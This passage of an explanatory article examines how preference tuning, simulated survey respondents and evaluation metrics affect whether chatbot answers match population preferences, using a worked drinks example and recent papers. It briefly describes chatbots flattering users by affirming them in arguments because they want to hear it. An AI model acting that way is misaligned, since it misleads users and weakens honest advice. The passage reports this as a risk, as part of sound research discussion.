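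Everyone in ImageGem generated at least one image, and a third uploaded a LoRA. The dataset therefore leaves out people who only browse, people who prefer other tools, and people who gave up before sharing anything. A developer could learn a lot about enthusiasts from it, but little about someone who wants one picture for a birthday card. Comparison mode is similarly limited to people who already use the chatbot and are willing to answer when prompted.

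### Simulated respondents

A researcher could in principle use a language model to estimate how people missing from these records would answer a survey. The researcher describes a person to the model, asks a survey question, and reads off the probability the model gives each option.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, used language models to simulate answers to 100 questions from five large surveys. They compared the simulated answers with the full survey results using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the response scale to make two distributions match. Qwen3-4B, without fine-tuning, had an average distance of 0.808. Random samples of 1,000 to 4,000 real respondents had an average distance of 0.135, so a researcher who already had such a sample would have estimated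 the full results much more accurately from it than from the model.

The paper's method, Distribution Shift Alignment (DSA), starts from that sample. It assumes that a model may mispredict how many people like sports cars but may correctly predict that younger people like them more.

1. Researchers train the model on the sample until its probabilities match the answers of each group.
2. They compare groups that differ in a single trait, such as living in the country or in town, and pool many such pairs to estimate how the trait shifts people's answers.
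3. They use that shift to predict a small group's answers from those of a larger group, and train the model towards the prediction.

Suppose only 12 older country people rated coffee, and their average was 8 out of 10. Older townspeople gave it an average of 6, and in other age groups country people rated it one point lower than townspeople did. The 8 is probably a fluke, and this procedure would pull the estimate towards 5.

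DSA reduced the average distance to 0.106. It matched the accuracy of ordinary samples with 53% to 69% less data, so 310 to 465 real responses could be as accurate as 1,000. For at least 94% of groups, its estimates were closer to the full survey than the sample was. The advantage became marginal with large samples and was smaller for new populations. Compared with a method that only matches the sample's answers, DSA reduced the distance by about 21% for new questions in familiar countries, but by only 12% for familiar kinds of question in new countries.

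The saving applies to random error, not bias. Huang and colleagues say they aim to estimate what a larger survey with the same questionnaire would have found, not people's preferences "in an absolute sense". If a developer applied DSA to the panel with 95% adopters, the estimate of 68.5% might become more precise, but the population figure would still be 50.2%.

### Models of whole countries

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built models to represent the populations of the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. They started from a dataset of people's choices between two replies, which also recorded each person's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. They then had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, use theories of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world to explain why someone with that background might have made each choice. They trained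 a separate model for each country on the choices, with the explanations as context.

They compared each model's answers with four targets:

- For personality, they used a 120-item questionnaire and the Wasserstein distance.
- For culture, they asked open-ended questions about social norms, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers agreed with the reference answers.
- For values, they used Pew's international opinion surveys and added up the differences between the shares choosing each option.
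- For morality, they did the same with the World Values Survey.

They converted the four scores to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. On average, the PALMs scored 8.6% higher than the best alternative, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table also shows the average without culture, the only score that depended on another model's judgement.

| Country | PALM, all four | Gemini, all four | PALM, without culture | Gemini, without culture |
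|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.726 | 0.642 | 0.710 | 0.687 |
| India | 0.738 | 0.646 | 0.746 | 0.732 |
| Brazil | 0.618 | 0.592 | 0.660 | 0.657 |
| France | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Italy | 0.703 | 0.643 | 0.735 | 0.724 |

When culture is excluded, the average lead shrinks to about 1.2%, and the French model falls behind Gemini. Most of the headline result depends on GPT-4o's judgements, though these may be accurate.

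Dey and colleagues also tested the models on data they had not trained on. On PRISM, which collects ratings from real chatbot users, the Brazilian model predicted which of two replies a person preferred 68.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Gemini. The Indian model did so 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.3%. These gains are more convincing because PRISM records people's own judgements, although the models still got about a third of the pairs wrong, compared with half for guessing. On SimBench, which compares simulated and human answers, the PALMs came closest to the human answers on 15 of 17 datasets.

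A simulator that ranks options much as people do in one country may not do so in another. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared how people and three simulators ranked a set of proposals. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 in France but from 0.13 to 0.67 in Brazil. One simulator came closest to people in both Chile and France, but a different one came closest in Brazil.

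### When a model's picture of people judges another model

Using simulated people to assess a chatbot can be circular. Suppose the drink chatbot still answers 60/30/10, and its developer asks another language model to play 10,000 users. Because the two models learned from similar text, the simulated users choose coffee 58% of the time, tea 31% and water 11%. The chatbot then appears to be off by only 2 answers in 100, when it is really off by 20. A better chatbot that answered 40/40/20 would appear to be off by 18.

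Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it, since they may share the same misconceptions about people. Only real people's choices that nobody used to build or select the simulator can provide an independent check. The developer would recruit people from the target population, show them the same prompts and options as the simulated users, and compare the results group by group. With 400 people, the typical random error in coffee's share would be about 2.5 points, small enough to tell 40% from 58%. The developer should also check whether the simulator does better than the human sample alone, as Huang and colleagues did.

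Passing this check supports using the simulator for similar questions and the same groups. It doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for groups missing from the check, which are often the groups a developer most wants to simulate. A model may also describe a group's preferences accurately without reproducing them in its own answers.

### Choosing between the sources

| Source | Cost | Main bias | Population it can speak for |
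|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | High for each answer, especially from people who are hard to reach | Who agrees to answer, and traits nobody recorded | Any group that researchers can reach and whose size they know |
| Behaviour | Very low once the product is running | Layout, impulse and habit | People who use the product and leave a record |
| Simulated users | Very low for each answer, plus the cost of human data for training and checking | The model's misconceptions, and any bias in the survey it learned from | Groups for which real answers have confirmed the simulation |

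The drink chatbot's developer could use logs to detect a rise in evening requests, and a validated simulator to make estimates for small groups of users less noisy. But if the target population includes people who don't use the chatbot, the survey budget should go to them first, because the logs contain no data on them and a simulator built from current users' data wasn't trained on their answers.

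## What preference tuning produces, and whether it should match preferences

Even if a developer knew that users' preferences over the three drinks were split exactly 40/40/20, tuning the chatbot on those preferences would still leave its answers some way from that split, because the KL penalty pulls them towards the reference model, which learned from the training data. Researchers also disagree about whether the developer should want the answers to match the split.

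### The answers that tuning aims for

Write π for the chatbot's output distribution, π_ref for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward model's score for answer y. Preference tuning looks for the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's answers. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of tuning methods, state the solution:

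$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The objective is the average, over the chatbot's answers, of r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y).
2. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the first two terms combine into β log(π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)).
3. That product equals Z π*(y), so the whole objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
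4. The chatbot cannot change β log Z, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π = π*.

Tuning therefore multiplies each answer's old share by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the drinks, assume that users follow the Luce rule, so that their first-choice shares and their implicit preference distribution are both 40/40/20. Set each score to the logarithm of the drink's share, and set β to 1:

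| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's share | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Factor from the score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Share after tuning | 63% | 32% | 5% |

One round of training on users' picks produced this same split in the earlier example, with water below its share in both the data and the users' preferences. The chatbot's average score has risen with tuning, but it is now off by 23 answers in 100, up from 20.

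No value of β would fix this. At β = 10 the split is about 60/30/9, close to the reference model's. At β = 0.1 it is 67/33, with water in about one answer in 9,000. Coffee stays twice as common as tea at every β, because their equal scores leave the ratio of their shares unchanged. And if the reference model gave water zero probability, the tuned model would too, whatever score water received, since any multiple of zero is zero.

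DPO has the same target distribution. Raheja and Pochhi note that it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, which makes it more prone to overfitting. Real training runs also stop before they reach the optimum, so a given chatbot only approximates the distribution the formula describes.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Dropping the KL penalty is one way to cause it. If 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, coffee gets a slightly higher score, and a chatbot that only maximises the score will suggest coffee every time.

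The penalty can also cause collapse. For any two answers A and B, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \cdot e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 99 times as often as tea, while users like tea twice as much as coffee. At β = 1 the tuned chatbot still suggests coffee 49.5 times as often as tea, or 98% of the time. A perfect reward model wouldn't help, because the imbalance comes from the reference model.

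Raheja and Pochhi cite Xiao and colleagues but present collapse as the result of leaving out the penalty, whereas Xiao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reference model used in the penalty. Both can be right, because tiny differences in score determine the outcome when the penalty's weight, β, is small, and the reference model's biases determine it when β is large.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided reference models are by having two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two replies to each prompt. One reply was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences between them were much more even. The researchers suspect length is responsible, because every extra token lowers a reply's probability.

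This is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because it compares individual wordings. A user who asks for a drink cares which drink the chatbot suggests, and there are vastly more ways to suggest tea in twenty tokens than in ten. Each long reply can therefore be very rare even if the chatbot suggests tea half the time. The experiment doesn't show how often reference models favor one kind of answer that strongly.

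### An entropy term that restores matching

Xiao and colleagues' remedy takes the reference model out of the objective and rewards the chatbot for variety instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y) - \log \pi(y)]$$

The average of −log π(y) is the entropy of the output distribution, which is highest when every answer is equally common. The same steps as before show that the best π is proportional to e^r(y), which is exactly 40/40/20 for the drinks. Under this objective, a chatbot that always suggests coffee scores −0.92, the 60/30/10 split scores −0.09, and 40/40/20 scores the maximum of 0.

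They also prove that no substantially different bonus would work. Suppose the developer adds to each score some function R of the answer's own probability. If the optimum has to match the preference distribution whatever that distribution is, R must satisfy

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

and every solution has the form R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants make no difference to the chatbot. C₁ adds the same amount to every answer, and C₂/π always averages out to C₂ times the number of possible answers. The entropy term must also have a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.5, the drinks come out at 44/44/11, and with a weight of 2, at 37/37/26.

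On real text, the method produced gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's tokens are on average, and lower values usually mean more natural text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344 with the entropy term and about 7 with the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues think this probably happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless. If the three drinks have factors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a million meaningless strings have a factor of 0.001 each, the strings' factors add up to 1,000 and the drinks' to 1. The chatbot would then name a drink in about 0.1% of its answers.

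The practical version, conditional preference matching, applies the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference model passes a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. This removes most gibberish, but it can also suppress a sensible answer that the reference model rarely gives. If water's 10% falls below the threshold, the chatbot will suggest coffee 49% of the time, tea 49% and water 2%. Coffee and tea are now equally likely, but water is even rarer than under ordinary tuning.

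Xiao and colleagues tested this on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they used KL divergence to compare the tuned model's relative probabilities for two replies with the reward model's. A divergence of 0 would be a perfect match. The last column gives the result for the best threshold they tried.

| Model | β | With the KL penalty | With conditional matching |
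|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The improvements of 29% and 41% in the paper's summary come from the first and last rows, which use different values of β. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by β, so at β = 0.1 they were matching a much sharper distribution than the one the reward model had learned. In the drink example, this would change the target from 40/40/20 to half coffee, half tea and almost no water.

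Entropy also fell in every setting Xiao and colleagues tried, although the method was supposed to increase variety. They suggest that the method may concentrate the model on answers above the threshold. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 with the best threshold, the average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254. All the divergences measure agreement with a reward model, so even a score of 0 would not show that the chatbot matched any group of people.

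These are old results on small models, and later work has focused more on the objective than on repeating the measurement. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025), argue that the standard objective lacks a theoretical justification and gives models an incentive to answer deterministically. Assuming that comparisons carry information about a target language model, they derive three objectives for learning it. The error bound for each is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. In their experiments, one of the three objectives, preference distillation, consistently matched or outperformed RLHF and DPO. This is encouraging, but a model can do well on tasks without giving each answer as often as people prefer it.

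### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the scores have been accurate. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper at ICML 2026, makes the case that they lean towards familiar text because raters do. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper treats this typicality bias as an addition to the score:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \text{noise}$$

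Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and the reference model's log-probability stands in for how familiar it sounds. Putting this score into the tuning formula, and leaving out the noise, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the reference model's shares are now raised to the power of 1.5, so they count more than once. The chatbot says coffee about 72% of the time, tea 25% and water 2%, which is off by 32 answers in 100.

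A weaker KL penalty makes this worse. With accurate scores, lowering β to 0.1 gave coffee 67% and tea 33%. With α = 0.5, the exponent rises to 6 and coffee gets more than 98%. When people like two answers equally, even a small bias towards the familiar one breaks the tie, and a low β magnifies the difference. Xiao and colleagues' entropy term would limit the damage but not undo it, because it would match the biased scores, giving 52% coffee, 37% tea and 11% water.

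The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that were rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the reply with the higher log-probability per token more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

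These estimates are weights on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so they can't go directly into the exponent. The two measures are the same for a single-token answer like "coffee". For a reply of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total, so at β = 1 the exponent would be 1.0057, not 1.57. The bias could still matter, because if one reply averages 0.5 more log-probability per token than another, the bias multiplies the odds in that reply's favour by 1.3 at β = 1 and by 17 at β = 0.1.

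Some of this may not be bias. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and a clear, well-organised reply may be both more probable and more helpful. Some raters may also enjoy familiar jokes. If so, they have reported their preference accurately, and the harm appears only when a chatbot tells everyone the same joke.

### Asking for several answers at once

The paper is named after its remedy, verbalized sampling, a prompt that needs no new training. In its example, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same, most likely joke each time. Verbalized sampling instead asks for five jokes with the probability of each, and the most likely list contains different jokes. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, raised scores from human evaluators by 25.7%, and recovered about two thirds of the diversity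 the model had before tuning. More capable models benefited more.

Later tests are less favourable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared it with a plainer prompt that asks for all the answers the model can think of, without probabilities. They scored each set of answers by the total quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the highest possible total. With 50 answers to each open-ended prompt, the results were:

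| Model | List all answers | List all answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% |

On questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country, adding probabilities helped Llama slightly (89.8% against 88.6%) and hurt GPT-4o (84.3% against 89.8%). This suggests that most of the benefit of verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list, though the test covered only two models, neither of them recent. The result doesn't contradict the finding that verbalized sampling beats asking for one joke at a time.

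Asking for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. When Liu and colleagues used a random model for each prompt, asking for all answers instead of one raised the number of distinct answers from about 14 to 28 out of 50. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers got worse as a list went on. *Creative Priming* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newer models. Verbalized sampling gave very diverse responses but scored lower on quality than direct requests, with 83.2 versus 90.6 on GPT-5-nano and 85.2 versus 89.7 on GPT-5.4. Combining it with varied starting ideas from a separately trained model gave the best results on measures that included both diversity and quality.

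A developer with access to a tuned model's parameters can also restore some of its layers to their values from before tuning, as *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) does. In three families of models, this produced more diverse answers than the original tuned models gave, while keeping most of them correct. The advantage remained when all the models used verbalized sampling.

None of these methods is designed to match users' preferences. Verbalized sampling is meant to recover the distribution the model learned in pretraining, and restoring old layers moves the model in the same direction. In the drink example, a completely successful method would move the chatbot from 72/25/2 back to 60/30/10. That would reduce the off-target answers from 32 in 100 to 20, but it would leave the original gap between the data and users' preferences unchanged.

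### One suggestion for one person

A developer who could hit any target would still have to choose one. Suppose each user wants one particular drink and the chatbot makes a single suggestion. A chatbot that matches the first-choice shares suggests coffee to 40% of the coffee drinkers, tea to 40% of the tea drinkers and water to 20% of the water drinkers, which satisfies

$$0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.36$$

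or 36% of users. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 40%. Even the untuned 60/30/10 split satisfies 38%, and the tuned 63/32/5 split satisfies 39% despite being further from users' preferences.

If the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible with one answer each, always giving the favourite answer does at least as well as giving each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Matching the shares in this way satisfies, on average, a fraction of people equal to the sum of the squared shares. That sum can never exceed the largest share, which is the fraction the favourite satisfies.

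Maximising looks even better when people's second choices matter. In the earlier ranking example, a chatbot that always suggested tea would give 40% of users their favourite drink and the rest their second choice. A chatbot that suggested each drink as often as users rank it first would give 32% of users the drink they like least. Researchers who study distortion also judge methods by users' average satisfaction.

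Maximising is also easier to do from preference records, because the developer has to find only the best answer instead of estimating the exact share of every answer, including the rare ones.

### Many answers across a society

The argument for matching preferences is much stronger when the same system answers millions of people. If a million users ask for a drink suggestion and 400,000 of them want coffee, a chatbot that always suggests coffee satisfies those 400,000 but never suggests what the other 600,000 want. If people follow its suggestions and write about them, the next model's training data will mention coffee even more often.

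Whether that justifies matching depends on how the benefits add up. Let p(y) be the share of users who prefer answer y, and q(y) the share of the chatbot's answers that suggest it. If every suitable suggestion is worth the same, the total is the sum of p(y)q(y), and the chatbot should always give the favourite. But suppose the first few suggestions of water are worth more than later ones. One way to write this is

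$$\sum_y p(y) \log q(y)$$

where halving a drink's share of the suggestions costs the people who like it the same amount, whatever the share was before. This total is highest when q equals p, so matching is exactly right. With square roots in place of logarithms, the benefit of extra suggestions shrinks more slowly, and the best split is 44/44/11, between matching and maximising.

A good drink suggestion probably helps a thirsty person about as much even if a thousand strangers have just received the same one. Stories and research ideas are different, because the thousandth version of a plot adds little to what people can read, even if each person who asked for it was pleased. A developer could reasonably maximise preferences for requests like drink suggestions and match them for requests like stories and research ideas.

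There is some evidence that chatbots converge on the same creative ideas, but less than some researchers have claimed. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", and reported that metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 750 responses from 15 newer models. They found that 80.5% of responses compared time to a river, while the rest were spread across many rarer ideas instead of forming a second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

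Neither team collected metaphors from people, so their results don't show how much the models narrow the range. If 80% of people would also compare time to a river, the models haven't narrowed it at all, but if only 20% would, they have narrowed it a great deal. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, but they don't rule it out. They also show that a change of prompt reliably increases measured diversity, so even a real problem might not need new training.

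Xiao and colleagues defend matching with a different example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. That is a good reason for a model to learn the shares, but a reply stating them would help the chain more than a randomly drawn recommendation.

### Several options, or the user's own

Matching users' preferences in total also doesn't determine which user gets which answer. A chatbot that suggested each user's favourite drink would suggest coffee 40% of the time, tea 40% and water 20%, as a matching chatbot does, but it would satisfy everyone instead of 36% of users. To do this, it would need to know each user's preference, and the easiest way to find out may be to ask.

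Asking one question can beat both of the other policies. Suppose the chatbot asks "Hot or cold?" and then suggests water to everyone who says cold and coffee to everyone who says hot. It satisfies all the water drinkers and all the coffee drinkers, who make up 60% of users. In the earlier example with mornings and evenings, suggesting the favourite for the time of day satisfies 58%, and the chatbot doesn't need to ask anything if it has access to the time.

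Questions also take up the user's time. If "Hot or cold?" drove away more than a third of users, the chatbot would satisfy fewer than 40% and would do better to suggest coffee. Asking "Which drink do you want?" would be accurate but useless to someone who asked for a suggestion because they couldn't decide. A good question is easier for the user to answer than the one they started with.

Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can adopt a particular user's or group's perspective. The main risks of adapting to users this way are wrong guesses and flattery. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people preferred the more personalised of two replies no more often than the less personalised one. A chatbot that adapts to a user's taste in drinks can just as easily tell them they were right in an argument because they want to hear it.

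Their other alternative, Overton pluralism, is a single reply that sets out the range of reasonable answers. For drinks, this is a short list, which serves everyone who doesn't mind choosing. This approach makes most sense on questions of value, such as whether a country should lower its voting age. A chatbot that matched opinion polls by arguing for one side in 60% of conversations and the other in 40% would look balanced in an audit, but each user would see only one side and couldn't know it had been picked at random. A reply that presents both cases gives every user the same information. The developer still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and can't do that by popularity alone.

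### Facts and harm

Users' preferences are no guide to a question with one correct answer, and Xiao and colleagues ask for a model to match preferences only where the response depends on opinion or taste. A chatbot that matched its users' preferences would repeat a misconception as often as users held it, and one that always gave the most popular answer would repeat it every time if most users held it.

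User preferences may also fail to account for harm to people who aren't users. Suppose the chatbot can also suggest beer, and that among users who say they are about to drive, 36% would pick coffee, 36% tea, 18% water and 10% beer. Other people on the road have an interest in what the chatbot suggests, but even a perfect survey of the target population would leave them out.

The alternative is to hold the chatbot to norms that suit its role, as a pharmacist follows rules on safe doses whatever a customer asks for. On this view, preferences are often good evidence of what helps people, but they don't define it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this distinction, because participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

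Someone has to write the norms, though, and people disagree about harm as well as about drinks. A defender of preferences could also reply that norms are another kind of preference. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer may still support a rule that chatbots should be honest, and a developer could survey people about rules as easily as about answers. If so, much of the disagreement is about which preferences should have priority. For facts and safety, judgements about rules seem the better guide, because people can make them without a tempting answer in front of them and can consider other people's interests.

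The table applies each policy to the three kinds of prompt from the first section. In the last column, a researcher wants 1,000 simulated drink orders from office workers.

| Policy | Largest Spanish-speaking country | "Suggest a drink" | 1,000 office workers' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match users' first choices | Wrong as often as users are | Satisfies 36% | Accurate only if office workers order what users prefer |
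| Always give the favourite | Wrong whenever most users are | Satisfies 40% | 1,000 coffees |
| List the options | Suggests doubt where there is none | Covers everyone but leaves them to choose | Gives no count of orders |
| Adapt to the user | Tells users what they already believe | Satisfies up to 100% | Reflects the researcher's taste |
| Follow norms | Gives the correct answer | Rules out harmful drinks only | Requires true frequencies, whatever users like |

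No policy does well in every column, but a developer can combine policies. For the driver, a norm rules out beer, and rescaling the remaining shares gives 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water. The chatbot can then ask whether the driver wants a hot or cold drink. It needs a rule for matching or maximising only if the driver doesn't say.

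## Testing a model's answers against a population's choices

Whichever policy a developer chooses for the drink chatbot, someone has to check what it actually suggests. If the aim is to match users' first choices, the basic test has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the target population and the model's settings, which should be the ones users get.
2. Show people from that population every type of answer, and record which one each person would pick.
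3. Put each prompt to the model many times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Sort the model's answers into the types that people chose from.
5. Measure how far the model's shares are from people's first-choice shares, and how far they are from the shares in the training data.

The distance to people's choices is the preference gap. The distance to the data helps to explain it. Both are usually total variation (TV) distances. With p(y) and q(y) for the two shares of answer y, the TV distance is

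$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A distance of 0.20 means that 20 answers in 100 would have to change for the two distributions to match, which is how earlier sections counted errors. The tuned chatbot's 63/32/5 split differs from users' 40/40/20 split by 23, 8 and 15 points. Half the total of these differences is 23 points, so the distance is 0.23.

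| Chatbot | Distance from the data (60/30/10) | Distance from users (40/40/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its data | 0 | 0.20 |
| After ordinary tuning (63/32/5) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Matches users' first choices | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always suggests coffee | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The tuned chatbot's answers are clearly closer to its training data than to its users' choices. This gives the developer reason to check the data first, though it doesn't prove that the data caused the answers. The test only works on prompts where the data and the users' choices differ. If both were split 40/40/20, the chatbot's answers would always be equally far from each. Testers outside the company rarely have the training data, but they can sample from the pretrained model as a rough substitute if the developer has published it.

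The last row shows that a large gap isn't always a fault, since a developer who decided to give everyone a single favourite would expect a distance of 0.60.

Sorting the answers can introduce errors. Suppose a chatbot suggests water 5% of the time, and a program that labels each answer "water" or "not water" is right 85% of the time for both kinds. The program will label 85% of the water answers and 15% of the other answers as water, so water will appear to make up 18.5% of the total. Such errors make a repetitive model look more varied than it is.

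### When the order of the answers matters

TV distance doesn't account for how close one answer is to another. That works for drinks, since nobody can say whether tea is closer to coffee or to water, but it works less well for ordered scales. If everyone in a survey answers "agree", a model that always answers "strongly agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both have a TV distance of 1 from the survey responses.

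The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. For a scale with K points, let F(k) be the share of answers at point k or below. Then

$$W(P, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

and dividing by K − 1 gives a score from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale, "strongly agree" is one step from "agree" and "strongly disagree" is three, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.75.

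Wasserstein distance can understate the error of a model that gives middle-of-the-scale answers. Suppose half of people answer 1 and half answer 5. A model that always answers 3 gives an answer nobody chose, while one that always answers 5 agrees with half the population. Both models have a Wasserstein distance of two steps, but their total variation (TV) distances are 1 and 0.5, respectively. Both measures are worth reporting for a divided population.

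KL divergence, which is used in the tuning penalty, is awkward for comparing a model's answers with people's choices. If people choose an answer that never appears in the model's sample, the divergence from people's choices to the model's is infinite, even if the model would have given that answer on the next try.

### How far off a perfect model would look

Suppose the chatbot matches its users perfectly and a tester samples it 20 times. The sample will contain exactly 8 coffees, 8 teas and 4 waters only about 4% of the time. The measured distance will average about 0.12, and about one time in five it will be at least 0.20, the true distance for a chatbot that copies its data.

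The noise floor is the average distance for a perfect model. For the three drinks, it is about 0.12 with 20 answers, 0.04 with 200, and 0.012 with 2,000. The floor rises with the number of possible answers, so a prompt with 20 equally popular answers needs about 200 samples to bring it down to 0.12. Sampling the users raises the floor too. For the drinks, it is about 0.05 with 200 answers from the chatbot and 400 from users.

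*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) corrects for this by reporting "excess TV", the measured distance minus the average distance for a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. A matched model should have an excess near zero. But the subtraction removes too much when a model is far off. With 20 answers, a chatbot that copied its data would measure about 0.21, only slightly above its true 0.20, because the noise partly cancels when the shares already differ. Subtracting the perfect sampler's 0.12 would leave 0.09. Drawing more answers is the better remedy, and it costs little compared with recruiting more people.

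### Preferred answers in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this general kind in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They also released a dataset, Community Alignment, discussed below. For the test, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample matched its population on age, gender, education and region.

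The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for help with stage fright or with choosing a gift for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 of them in their own language (in India, Hindi or English), with four possible answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked. For the other three, they had the same model write answers that reflected different values, then chose by hand one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

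The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified them as the main ways in which its answers varied:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress autonomy, tolerance and taking part in decisions.

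These dimensions covered 70% of the prompts. A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5 and a choice at the other end 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models that are no longer current, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 20 free-form answers per prompt from each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards one end of the dimension than the balanced answer did. It was right on 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled answers, depending on the language and the dimension.

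People's scores varied widely in every country and centred near "balanced". Almost all of the models' English answers scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and they aligned with only 41% of human preference scores. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved to the traditional and survival side in Hindi. Lowering the temperature did not consistently change the range of values covered.

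To get the 41%, the researchers took the lowest score that any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore describes how much of the human range the models overlapped. It is not the share of people whom the models satisfied or one minus a TV distance, and nobody rated the models' free-form answers.

The human scores also exclude choices of the ordinary Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from picking randomly among four options. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. The reason is fair, but the exclusion removes evidence that many people liked the model's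 default answers. When the researchers restored those choices, scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational, so the mismatch on the traditional dimension is the more secure result.

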